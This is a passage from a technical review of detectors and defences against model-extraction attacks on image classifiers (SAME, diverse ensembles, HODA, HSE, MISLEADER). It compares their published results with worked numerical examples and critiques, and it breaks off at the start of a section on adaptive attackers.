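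Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, replaced the autoencoder with simple filters. Some reduce the number of values a pixel can take, and others smooth differences between neighbouring pixels. The detector's score, from 0 to 2, is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after filtering. With several filters, it uses the highest score. Combinations of filters caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10, with false-alarm rates of 4% and 5%.

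Feature squeezing did much worse against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that closely resembles perturbed-seed extraction. FGSM uses the same formula as Jacobian augmentation in its loss form, but takes the gradient from the classifier under attack instead of a substitute. Feature squeezing caught every successful FGSM example on MNIST but only 21% on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM's changes were too large for their filters to remove. On these two datasets, the detector also caught only 20% to 22% of adversarial examples that failed to fool the classifier. Extraction queries don't have to fool the deployed model to be useful, so many perturbed seeds probably resemble these failures.

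Cleaning can also change the predictions for normal images. One of the smoothing filters reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.84% to 89.29%, and MagNet reduced another's from 90.6% to 86.8%. A legitimate query could cause a false alarm if cleaning changes its prediction. Both methods use a single classifier trained on uncleaned images, whereas SAME trains a second classifier on reconstructed ones.

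### How SAME scores a query

The provider prepares two networks. The first is a masked autoencoder, which has to rebuild a whole image after part of it has been hidden:

x̂ = d(e(b ⊙ x))

Here x is the image, b is a mask of zeros and ones that blanks out some pixels, e is the encoder, d is the decoder and x̂ is the reconstructed image. Training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over the deployed model's training images. Xie and colleagues used a small transformer as the encoder and trained the autoencoder for 500 passes through the data.

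The second network is the auxiliary model, which has the same architecture as the deployed model. The provider rebuilds every training image and trains the auxiliary model to minimise the average of

‖V(x) − A(x̂)‖²

where V(x) is the deployed model's prediction for the original image and A(x̂) is the auxiliary model's prediction for the copy. In effect, the provider extracts their own model. Xie and colleagues also write that they paired the rebuilt images with the original labels, which doesn't quite match this formula. The formula seems the better choice, because a model trained on the true labels would disagree with the deployed model wherever the deployed model is wrong, and honest customers' images would then look suspicious.

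Once both networks are ready, SAME handles each query in four steps:

1. The autoencoder rebuilds the query.
2. The deployed model classifies the original and the auxiliary model classifies the copy.
3. SAME computes the score S(x) = α‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α)‖V(x) − A(x̂)‖², where α is a weight between 0 and 1.
4. The provider chooses a response according to the score, such as refusing to answer or making the customer solve a computational puzzle first.

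### Why the reconstruction error misses perturbed seeds

A perturbed seed has the same content as a genuine image, and the autoencoder has learned to rebuild such content. If the attacker changes every pixel by λ and the autoencoder removes the whole change, the mean squared error per pixel rises by about λ², or 0.01 when λ is 0.1. The error rises by less if the autoencoder reproduces part of the change. The errors for normal images could easily differ from each other by more than this, since a plain blue sky is easier to rebuild than a leafy tree.

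Xie and colleagues tracked the reconstruction error over the 500 training passes. For Knockoff Nets and the data-free attack DFME, the gap in error between attack and normal images widened because the autoencoder improved only on images like its training data. For the Jacobian attack, the autoencoder got better at rebuilding both attack and normal images, so more training doesn't solve the problem of telling them apart.

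Comparing the two models' predictions should reveal more. A Jacobian step follows the substitute's gradient, so it changes a classifier's output much more than random noise of the same size would. It also adds an irregular pattern, which an autoencoder that fills in hidden areas from their surroundings can't easily reproduce. The reconstruction should therefore look more like the original seed than the query does. The auxiliary model then classifies an image close to the seed while the deployed model classifies the perturbed one, so their predictions can differ.

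If this explanation is right, COLOR should be harder to detect, because the autoencoder could recover its uniform colour shift from the visible pixels and keep it in the reconstruction. Both models would then classify the same tinted picture. Xie and colleagues did not test COLOR.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The classes are cat, dog and ship, in that order. The value of α is 0.5, and the reconstruction error is an average over all pixel values.

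| | Clean cat photograph | The same photograph, perturbed with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Deployed model, original image | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 |
| Auxiliary model, rebuilt image | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Squared difference between predictions | 0.0014 | 0.405 |
| Score | 0.011 | 0.218 |

For the perturbed image, the squared difference is 0.45² + 0.45² + 0² = 0.405, and the score is 0.5 × 0.030 + 0.5 × 0.405 = 0.218. This is about 20 times the clean image's score, although the reconstruction error is only 50% higher.

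Suppose an honest customer sends a photograph of a cat in long grass. The autoencoder loses much of the grass, so the reconstruction error is 0.045. That error alone would make this photograph look more suspicious than the perturbed cat, but the two models agree as closely as they did on the first clean image, so the combined score is only 0.023.

A perturbed image is much harder to separate from normal images when the perturbation has little effect on the deployed model. Suppose the deployed model gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for another perturbed cat, and the auxiliary model gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 for the copy. The squared difference is 0.017. With a reconstruction error of 0.030, the score is 0.023, the same as for the normal photograph.

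The choice of α also matters a lot. The published formula sums the reconstruction error over all pixels instead of averaging it. For a 32 × 32 colour image with 3,072 values, an average error of 0.020 becomes a total of 61, while the squared difference between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed 2. With α at 0.5, the predictions would hardly affect the score. Xie and colleagues don't report the α they used, so anyone repeating the experiment has to find a suitable value.

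### Results on digits and photographs

Xie and colleagues protected a three-layer network for MNIST and a larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The Jacobian attack started from 200 seeds and used a step size of 0.1. Knockoff Nets used digits from the related EMNIST collection or photographs from CIFAR-100.

SAME was compared with outlier exposure, which trains the deployed model to be unsure about a set of outliers, and with a diverse ensemble, a group of models trained to disagree about outliers. The outliers were Japanese characters for MNIST and Tiny ImageNet photographs for CIFAR-10. Each table entry gives AUROC followed by FPR95, both in per cent.

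| Deployed model | Attack | Queries | Outlier exposure | Diverse ensemble | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Jacobian | 1,000 | 58.70 / 84.60 | 66.06 / 79.60 | 93.30 / 27.40 |
| MNIST | Jacobian | 4,000 | 60.05 / 83.50 | 71.37 / 74.65 | 93.10 / 28.52 |
| MNIST | Knockoff Nets | 1,000 | 91.78 / 43.60 | 86.01 / 64.20 | 99.37 / 1.30 |
| MNIST | DFME | 1,000 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian | 6,000 | 74.53 / 64.37 | 73.59 / 71.35 | 80.89 / 56.68 |
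| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian | 10,000 | 73.68 / 63.14 | 74.17 / 69.98 | 80.66 / 58.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 6,000 | 77.38 / 60.77 | 71.72 / 72.52 | 84.03 / 43.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 6,000 | 74.02 / 44.30 | 80.35 / 49.72 | 97.64 / 12.52 |

SAME was much better than the other detectors at recognising perturbed digits, with an AUROC 27 points above that of the next-best detector. On CIFAR-10, its lead for Jacobian queries was only about six points, and a threshold that catches 95% of the attack queries would flag more than half of normal ones. Xie and colleagues write that SAME's superiority is more pronounced on CIFAR-10, which is true for DFME but not for the Jacobian attack.

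Feature squeezing's results for FGSM showed the same contrast between the two datasets. One possible reason is that the deployed and auxiliary models give different labels more often for photographs than for digits in honest queries. Xie and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.28% for a deployed model with SAME, almost certainly the CIFAR-10 one, since MNIST classifiers usually score about 99%. If each model misclassifies about 17% of images, their labels could differ for up to a third of honest queries. The real share is probably much lower, because the auxiliary model learns to copy the deployed model's mistakes. A more accurate deployed model might reduce these differences, and the CIFAR-10 models in several of the other studies reached about 94%.

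The SAME paper reports different AUROCs in its prose and its table for two attacks on CIFAR-10 with 6,000 queries. For Knockoff Nets, the AUROC is 92.53% in the prose and 84.03% in the table. For DFME, it is 100% in the prose and 97.64% in the table. The table is probably right, because its figures for 10,000 queries are similar (83.84% and 98.21%). Neither mismatch affects the results for perturbed seeds, but both add to the reasons for an independent check.

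### Seeds and early queries

SAME can't be expected to flag the seeds, because they are genuine images, so the attacker would still get labels for them. The reported figures also seem to leave out most of the seeds. If 200 of the 1,000 MNIST queries had been unaltered seeds that scored like normal images, a detector that caught every other query would have had an AUROC of about 90% and an FPR95 of about 75%. SAME did better than that on both measures.

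SAME's AUROC on MNIST was nearly the same for a budget of 1,000 queries as for 4,000. With 200 seeds, the first 1,000 queries cover two full rounds and the start of a third, while most of the first 4,000 come from the fourth and fifth rounds. If Xie and colleagues used the queries in the order the attack made them, SAME can detect altered queries even in the early rounds, when the substitute is inaccurate and its gradients have less effect on the deployed model. That would be an advantage over detectors that need a long query history.

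### What the auxiliary model contributes

Xie and colleagues also tested SAME with each half of its score alone. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 78% with the reconstruction error alone, 84% with the disagreement between the models alone, and 86% with both. On MNIST, it was 100% with the reconstruction error, 72% with the disagreement, and 99% with both, so the auxiliary model added nothing there. Xie and colleagues suggest that digits are so simple that the autoencoder rebuilds them almost perfectly. Meng and Chen had also found that MagNet needed only its reconstruction check on MNIST.

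These figures don't show how much the auxiliary model helps with perturbed seeds. Xie and colleagues don't name the attack in this experiment, and it can't have been the Jacobian attack alone, because the full detector scored 99% on MNIST here and only about 93% against that attack. The direct evidence is a pair of charts for Jacobian queries on CIFAR-10. The scores of attack and normal queries overlap heavily without the auxiliary model and separate more clearly with it. Xie and colleagues give no AUROC for the chart without the auxiliary model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

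The size of the encoder's compressed representation might involve a trade-off. A larger representation lets the autoencoder rebuild images in more detail, and it improved detection in a test that used only the reconstruction error. But with perturbed seeds, a more faithful autoencoder might also preserve more of the perturbation, which would make the two models disagree less. Xie and colleagues left the auxiliary model out of this test, so the results don't show whether this happens.

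### Varying the share of attack queries

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues varied the share of attack queries in the traffic from 1% to 90%. AUPR, the second measure in the table, summarises what fraction of a detector's alarms are correct as the provider lowers the threshold to catch more attack queries. All results are percentages.

| Deployed model | Share of attack queries | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
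|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.93 | 82.78 | 3.90 |
| MNIST | 10 | 99.15 | 97.79 | 3.70 |
| MNIST | 90 | 99.21 | 99.71 | 3.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 86.91 | 50.91 | 61.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.64 | 79.53 | 60.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 89.39 | 95.98 | 47.88 |

Xie and colleagues interpret the rise in AUPR as better detection of attack queries, but AUPR rises with their share of the traffic even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attack queries and flags 10% of normal ones. If attacks make up 1% of the traffic, only 8% of its alarms are correct. If they make up 90%, the figure is 99%.

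AUROC and FPR95 shouldn't depend on the share of attack queries. The fall in FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 61% to 48% probably reflects which queries ended up in each sample, especially if the samples with 1% attacks contained only a few attack queries. Xie and colleagues don't name the attack here either. The MNIST results are again too good to have come from Jacobian queries alone.

### Training time and access to data

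Xie and colleagues report a training time of 170 seconds for SAME, compared with 1,563 seconds for outlier exposure and 2,015 seconds for the diverse ensemble. These figures are for training the deployed model, which SAME leaves unchanged, so the 170 seconds may be that model's ordinary training time. It probably doesn't include training the autoencoder, because making 500 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in 170 seconds would mean processing nearly 150,000 images per second. The provider also has to rebuild the training set and train the auxiliary model.

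SAME has one clear advantage over the alternatives because it doesn't alter the deployed model. Accuracy was 83.28% with SAME, 80.83% with outlier exposure and 80.37% with the diverse ensemble. However, each query has to pass through the autoencoder and the auxiliary model as well as the deployed model, which probably at least doubles the computation per query.

Xie and colleagues present SAME as having minimal requirements. It doesn't need a set of outliers, a query history or access to the deployed model's internal features, but it does need the training data, or at least a large collection of similar images. A company that trained its own classifier normally has this data, but a cloud service that hosts a customer's finished model may not.

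### Other perturbations and later comparisons

All the results for perturbed seeds come from one attack with one step size, and the tests don't include T-RND or CloudLeak. Smaller steps should be harder to detect. At a step of 0.05, a fully removed perturbation can add at most about 0.0025 to the average reconstruction error, a quarter of the maximum at 0.1, and the deployed model's prediction should also change less.

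MagNet's history is a reason not to assume that SAME would do equally well against other perturbations. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) recounts that MagNet was less effective against EAD, an attack that measures the size of a change differently, even though the attacker didn't know MagNet was there. Attackers who knew about MagNet did far better. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated it in at least 99% of cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues did not test SAME against an adaptive attacker.

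No one seems to have independently replicated SAME's results as of late 2026, and later comparisons have mostly used other detectors. Yang and colleagues compared Model-Guardian with SEAT and FDINet. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) and *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) both included PRADA and SEAT in their comparisons on language-model traffic. Xie and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could test SAME on smaller steps, COLOR and a more accurate CIFAR-10 model without rebuilding it.

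## Disagreement among several models and training checkpoints

SAME gives two models two versions of each query. Other defenses give several models the same image and treat disagreement as a sign of an attack. The extra models can be an ensemble trained for this purpose, earlier training checkpoints of the deployed model, or small models trained on parts of its training data. The models usually agree on an ordinary image, but whether they agree on a perturbed seed depends on what makes them differ.

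### An ensemble trained to disagree about outliers

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, designed the diverse ensemble that Xie and colleagues later compared with SAME. They didn't intend it as a detector. Its purpose is to give thieves such inconsistent answers that they can't train a good copy. Five models take the place of the deployed model, and the provider trains them together on labelled training images and a separate set of unlabelled outliers. The loss is

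average L(fᵢ(x), y) + γ × log Σ exp(cos(f_a(o), f_b(o)))

The first term is the usual classification loss for a training image x with label y, averaged over the five models fᵢ, and it makes them agree on normal data. The second term, weighted by γ, makes them disagree on an outlier o. Its sum covers all ten pairs of models a and b. The cosine similarity, cos, between two models' lists of class probabilities is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when no class has a nonzero probability in both. The aim is to reduce the similarity of the most similar pair, but a maximum is awkward to optimise, so Kariyappa and colleagues used a smooth approximation of it.

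With three models there are three pairs. If all three models give the same probabilities for an outlier, the second term is log(3e) = 2.10. If each model gives 0.90 to a different class and 0.05 to each of the other two, the cosine for every pair is 0.11 and the term falls to 1.21.

Only one of the five models answers each query. A small network, trained on a secret and unrelated task such as reading house numbers, classifies the image, and the result determines which model answers. Similar images mostly get the same result, which makes it hard for an attacker to collect all five answers by altering an image slightly. But a seed and the queries made from it also mostly go to the same model, so the answers should be consistent. Kariyappa and colleagues give another reason to expect weak protection here: perturbed versions of genuine images "may not produce large discontinuities" in the predictions.

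Their results support this. The table shows the copies' percentage accuracy when the attacker sees probabilities. The perturbed-seed attacks ran for six rounds with a step size of 0.2.

| Deployed model | Jacobian attack, undefended | Jacobian attack, ensemble | T-RND, undefended | T-RND, ensemble | Knockoff Nets, undefended | Knockoff Nets, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.5 | 79.0 | 89.8 | 73.1 | 90.2 | 51.3 |
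| Fashion-MNIST | 73.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 34.8 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 21.4 | 21.0 | 85.4 | 68.5 |

The ensemble harmed the Knockoff Nets copies on all three datasets but the perturbed-seed copies only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the perturbed-seed copies already performed too poorly to get much worse. On Fashion-MNIST, they were useful, and the ensemble barely affected them.

### Turning agreement into a score

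To use the ensemble as a detector, the provider has to run all five models on every query and measure how much they disagree. For their comparison, Xie and colleagues used a score that is lower when the models agree, but they don't give its formula. One simple choice is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of predictions. The table applies this formula to invented predictions from three models for the classes cat, dog and ship.

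| Query | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat photograph | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Perturbed cat photograph | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Outlier | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.89 |

The perturbed photograph changes model 1's answer, but its score of 0.09 is far closer to the ordinary photograph's score than to the outlier's. A blurred photograph from a legitimate user could easily get the same score. This may be why the ensemble's AUROC for Jacobian queries was only 66% to 74% in the SAME comparison.

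*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* tested consensus on a larger scale, with models that nobody had trained to disagree. The defence uses 250 "teacher" models for MNIST and SVHN and 50 for CIFAR-10. Each teacher learns from its own part of the training data and votes for a class. The lack of consensus on a query is

½ Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ)

Here n* is the number of votes for the winning class, nᵢ is the number for another class i, and σ is the amount of random noise the method adds to the votes. The sum covers all the classes except the winner. The result estimates how likely the noise is to change the winner. With 50 teachers and σ at 2, a vote of 45 to 5 gives practically 0, a vote of 27 to 23 gives 0.08, and a vote of 26 to 24 gives 0.24. The defence converts this into a cost for each query and totals the costs for each account.

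| Deployed model | Queries | Cost of ordinary images | Cost of the Jacobian attack | Cost of Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 2,576 | 2,422 | 5,301 |
| SVHN | 24,000 | 7,918 | 8,763 | 15,656 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | 25,147 | 25,574 | 29,584 |

The Jacobian attack started from 150 seeds and used a step size of 0.1. Even after thousands of queries, its score for teacher disagreement was 6% lower than that of ordinary traffic on MNIST, 11% higher on SVHN and 2% higher on CIFAR-10. The score therefore barely distinguished the attacker from an honest customer on two of the three datasets. Knockoff Nets scored about twice as high as ordinary traffic on MNIST and SVHN.

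### Checkpoints from the deployed model's training

HODA, the detector designed by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, uses checkpoints as its extra models, which are copies of the deployed model that the provider saves during training. An easy image gets its final label early in training, while the label of a hard one keeps changing. An image's hardness is the number of the first checkpoint after which its predicted label stays the same, with checkpoints numbered from 0.

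One version of HODA, HODA-5, uses checkpoints from epochs 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The predictions in this example are invented.

| Query | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 60 | Epoch 80 | Epoch 100 | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | 0 |
| Cat in poor light | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat | 1 |
| Perturbed cat | cat | cat | dog | cat | cat | 3 |
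| Another perturbed cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | 4 |

The third query has a hardness of 3, even though four of the five checkpoints agree, because only the last change in the predicted label counts. HODA doesn't need the true label.

A single hard query proves little. When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured hardness over all 100 epochs with a MobileNet classifier, 7.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images were in the hardest tenth of the scale. HODA therefore counts how many of an account's queries have each hardness and compares this histogram with the one for normal images. The comparison uses the Pearson distance,

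distance = 1 − cov(H_n, H_u) / (s_n × s_u)

where H_n is the normal histogram, H_u is the user's, cov is their covariance, and s_n and s_u are their standard deviations. The distance is 0 when the two histograms have the same shape and 2 when they are exact opposites.

Suppose that out of 100 normal images, 70 have a hardness of 0, and 12, 8, 6 and 4 have a hardness of 1, 2, 3 and 4. An honest customer's counts might be 60, 16, 8, 10 and 6, which gives a distance of 0.0035. An attacker's might be 30, 22, 18, 16 and 14, which gives 0.072. The actual threshold for HODA-5 on CIFAR-10 was 0.044 with 100 queries, so HODA would flag only the attacker. The attacker's distance is fairly small even though the share of easy queries has fallen by more than half, because the Pearson distance depends only on a histogram's shape, not on how steep it is.

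The provider draws 40,000 random sequences of normal images and averages their histograms to get H_n. The threshold is the largest distance between H_n and any one of those histograms. Setting it doesn't require examples of attacks or a set of outliers.

### How well HODA detects perturbed seeds

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compared HODA with PRADA and VarDetect. VarDetect checks an account's encoded queries against the training data. HODA-11 uses 11 checkpoints. The last three columns show the percentage of simulated attackers that each detector caught.

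| Deployed model | Detector | Queries per account | False alarms | Jacobian attack | T-RND | Knockoff Nets, other CIFAR collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VarDetect | 100 | 0.15% | 100 | 100 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | HODA-5 | 100 | 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | HODA-11 | 50 | 0.02% | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | VarDetect | 100 | 0.09% | 100 | 100 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | HODA-5 | 100 | 0.02% | 100 | 100 | 97.1 |
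| CIFAR-100 | HODA-11 | 50 | 0.02% | 94.7 | 100 | 90.7 |

HODA-5 caught every perturbed-seed attacker using 100 queries from each, and flagged only one or two of the 10,000 simulated honest users. VarDetect also caught every attacker, but PRADA did not. HODA's advantage over VarDetect is therefore in detecting attacks that use natural images.

HODA recognises perturbed seeds easily even though ensembles mostly agree on them, partly because it judges 100 queries together, so a small difference per query is enough. But the consensus costs also covered thousands of queries, so the kind of disagreement probably matters too. The teachers are all fully trained, whereas HODA's early checkpoints have cruder decision boundaries, and a perturbation could change their labels more often. Small perturbations can also have large effects inside a network. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a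 survey of model stealing, describes a detector called SeInspect that relies on this. Its designers found that a slightly perturbed image can look identical to the original but have clearly different features in the deployed model's second-to-last layer.

The false-alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues set the threshold using images from one test set, then simulated honest users with other images from the same set. When honest users sent photographs from STL-10, which has nearly the same classes but comes from a different source, HODA-11 wrongly flagged 5.27% of these users. Raising the threshold from 0.154 to 0.25 reduced this to almost zero with almost no loss of detection. A provider would need some realistic customer traffic to know that the threshold had to be raised.

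The test also provides little evidence about detection at the start of an attack, because each simulated attacker sent a random selection of queries from a complete attack. On CIFAR-10, a selection of 100 queries contained only one seed on average. A real attacker would send all 500 seeds first, and because these are genuine images, their hardness histogram should look normal. The published algorithm compares the histograms only once, when the account reaches a set number of queries. If that number is 100, the check would run while this attacker was still sending seeds. A provider could repeat the check on each new batch of 100, and the sixth batch would be the first to contain perturbed queries.

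Queries from the first rounds may also be harder to recognise than those in the test. In each round of the Jacobian attack, the attacker picked up to 2,000 samples at random from the growing set and perturbed them. By the time the set reached 50,000, the average sample had been perturbed about four times. A sample perturbed only once is closer to its seed, and its hardness might be closer to normal. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues don't report detection rates for each round.

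### DiMEx and the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble

Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, present both a new attack and a defence against it. The attack needs no genuine images. It uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that produces pictures from a compressed representation known as a latent code, and it perturbs these codes instead of pixels:

1. The attacker chooses a latent code z and has the generator turn it into an image. A search method called Bayesian optimisation makes the choice, using earlier results to predict which codes are worth trying. To keep the search manageable, it varies only a few numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into a full code.
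2. The search favours images about which the deployed model is uncertain, measured by the entropy of its class probabilities. Such images should lie near decision boundaries.
3. Around each promising code, the attacker makes a cloud of new codes, z + ε, where ε is random Gaussian noise. The generator turns these into images too, and the attacker sends them to the deployed model.
4. The attacker trains the substitute on the answers and returns to step 1.

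The cloud plays the same role as a family of perturbed seeds, but a small change to a latent code can alter an object's shape or background instead of adding a faint pattern to the image's pixels. The images look plausible from the first query, whereas most data-free attacks begin with noise.

With 2,000 queries and only labels returned, DiMEx reached 52.1% agreement with a model trained on SVHN, compared with 45.2% for Knockoff Nets and 35.6% for the data-free attack DFME. With 100,000 queries, DFME reached 94.1%, slightly better than DiMEx's 92.4%. DiMEx's search maximises entropy, but a single label has none, and Thesia and Suthar don't explain what the search uses instead when only labels are returned.

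Their defence, the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble (HSE), applies two checks. The first uses N small sub-models, each trained on part of the deployed model's data. For a query x, the consensus score is

C(x) = (1/N) Σ 1[M(x) = Sᵢ(x)]

where M(x) is the deployed model's label, Sᵢ(x) is the label from sub-model i, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If four of five sub-models agree with the deployed model, C is 0.8. HSE flags the query if C is below a threshold. The provider may divide the training data at random or by class, but dividing it by class seems risky. A sub-model that has never seen a cat can't agree that an honest customer's photograph shows one.

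If a query passes, HSE checks whether the account's recent queries are moving in one direction. It takes the features h from the deployed model's second-to-last layer and calculates the step from each query to the next, v_t = h_t − h_{t−1}. The drift score is the average cosine similarity between successive steps:

drift = average of (v_t · v_{t−1}) / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_{t−1}‖)

Four queries with features at 0, 1, 2 and 3 along a line have a drift of 1, because every step points the same way. HSE flags the account if the drift is too high.

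Thesia and Suthar expect honest customers to have a drift of about 0, as in a random walk, where each step goes in a new random direction from the current position. But independent queries each go to a new random position, wherever the last one was. In a space with many dimensions, three unrelated points A, B and C form a nearly equilateral triangle, so the steps from A to B and from B to C have a cosine similarity of about −0.5. Honest customers should therefore be further below the threshold than Thesia and Suthar assume, which helps the defender. A camera approaching a road sign is a likely exception, since the features of successive frames could well change steadily in one direction.

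### Results for HSE

The table shows the results for DiMEx against a CIFAR-10 model.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Loss of accuracy for legitimate users | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – | 12.4 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1 points | 45.1 ms |
| HSE, consensus only | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 13.8 ms |
| HSE, drift only | 41.2% | 0.5 points | 12.9 ms |
| HSE, both checks | 21.6% | 1.4 points | 14.2 ms |

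HSE reduced the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 21.6%, but Thesia and Suthar don't define the success rate, which could mean the share of queries that got through or the quality of the copy. They also give no false-alarm rate. The loss of accuracy may partly reflect wrongly flagged queries, but they don't say how they counted those queries.

The drift check's strong performance is hard to explain. The images in a DiMEx cloud come from independent random changes to the same code, so by the same triangle argument their drift should also be about −0.5. The search may move steadily through the latent space, but each batch of queries it sends is a cloud. The drift scores of honest and attack traffic would settle the question, but Thesia and Suthar don't report them.

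HSE was tested only against DiMEx, so there is no evidence of how it handles seeds perturbed at the pixel level. The drift check would probably miss the basic Jacobian attack, because successive queries usually come from different seeds and so differ from one another much as an honest customer's do. The consensus check has a better chance of catching it, because a perturbation that pushes an image across the deployed model's boundary might not push it across the sub-models' boundaries. But this check closely resembles the vote among teachers, which hardly distinguished the Jacobian attack from ordinary traffic.

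### Why the models disagree and what they cost

Each method relies on a different explanation of why models disagree. The diverse ensemble disagrees because its training rewards disagreement on a chosen set of outliers, so the method works only if the attacker's queries resemble those outliers. HODA's checkpoints disagree about images that the training data supports poorly, whatever the reason. HSE's sub-models disagree because each was trained on different data, and Thesia and Suthar assume that an image optimised against the deployed model won't affect the others in the same way. HODA's explanation fits perturbed seeds best, and HODA is the only one of the three methods with strong detection results for them.

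| Method | Extra training | Models run per query | Stored for each account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse ensemble, as published | five models trained together | one, plus a small network that selects it | nothing |
| Diverse ensemble, as a detector | five models trained together | five | nothing |
| HODA | none if the checkpoints exist | 5 or 11, including the deployed model | 5 or 11 counts |
| HSE | N small sub-models | the deployed model and up to N sub-models | features of recent queries |

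HODA uses far less memory than PRADA, which stores whole images. Its main drawback is that every query needs 5 or 11 predictions. The checkpoints can run in parallel, so customers don't have to wait longer, but the provider has to pay for the extra processors. For a large model, that could make the service several times more expensive to run. HSE added less than 2 milliseconds per query in the published test, but Thesia and Suthar don't report how many sub-models they used.

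HODA is also awkward for a service that hosts other companies' finished models, because the checkpoints may no longer exist. A provider with the training data might get around this by training a second, perhaps smaller, network and using its checkpoints, since Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that hardness is similar across architectures. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 was 0.78, the same as between two separately trained ResNet-18 models.

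### The objection that attack queries can be in-distribution

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MISLEADER* that most defences against extraction rest on the unreliable assumption that attack queries are out-of-distribution. Companies now train large models on huge, varied collections of public data, and attackers may have similarly broad data that suits the task. If so, attackers' and customers' queries come from much the same source, and no comparison with the training data will reliably separate them.

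The proof-of-work experiments support this for an attacker with plenty of genuine images. In the MixMatch attack, the attacker sent 8,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images and trained the substitute on the answers and 8,000 unlabelled images. The substitute reached 91.7% accuracy. The cost per query was 2.80, compared with 2.79 for ordinary traffic, so the teachers' votes showed practically no difference between the two. HODA would presumably miss this attack too, because genuine images from the right domain should have a normal hardness histogram.

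The objection applies only partly to perturbed seeds. They begin as in-distribution images, which explains the diverse ensemble's poor results, but perturbation changes them, and HODA's results suggest that the change is detectable across 100 queries. An attacker with a few seeds has to alter them to get enough queries, while an attacker with thousands of genuine images can submit them unaltered.

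Cheng and colleagues respond by giving up detection altogether. Their defence, also called MISLEADER, answers every query with the averaged probabilities of three models that have different architectures. Each model d learns by solving

min over d, max over s of [ average L(f(x), d(x)) − λ′ × average L(s(x̃), d(x̃)) ]

f is the original deployed model, s is a simulated attacker's substitute, x is a training image, x̃ is an altered training image, and λ′ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps d close to f on unaltered images. The second trains s to match d on altered images while training d to be hard to match.

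On CIFAR-10, copies made with Knockoff Nets reached 54.9% accuracy against MISLEADER, compared with 68.5% against the diverse ensemble and 85.4% against an undefended model. MISLEADER had a weaker effect on DFMS, a data-free attack, when it received only labels, reducing the copies' accuracy from 84.7% to 71.0%. The defended CIFAR-10 model was slightly more accurate than the original, at 95.5% compared with 94.9%.

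Cheng and colleagues did not test perturbed seeds. Their training alterations include cropping, rotation and changes of colour, so the simulated attacker's images resemble COLOR's queries more than those of the Jacobian attack. A simple way to test whether the method also works against attackers who start from a few genuine samples would be to replace some of these alterations with gradient-based perturbations.

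## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates given so far were measured against attackers who made no effort to hide. A real attacker can read the paper that describes a detector, download any released code, and use a few throwaway accounts to learn what triggers an alarm. An attacker who changes the attack to avoid a known detector is called an adaptive attacker.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. Juuti and colleagues applied this principle to PRADA, which tests whether the distances between an account's queries follow a bell curve. Their simulated attacker even knew the alarm threshold, δ, which a provider would normally keep secret. This was sensible because δ is a single number that an attacker could probably estimate by getting a few accounts blocked. MagNet,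 the adversarial-example detector that resembles SAME, failed against attackers who knew its design, which shows that tests without such attackers can miss weaknesses.

### What a fair test reports

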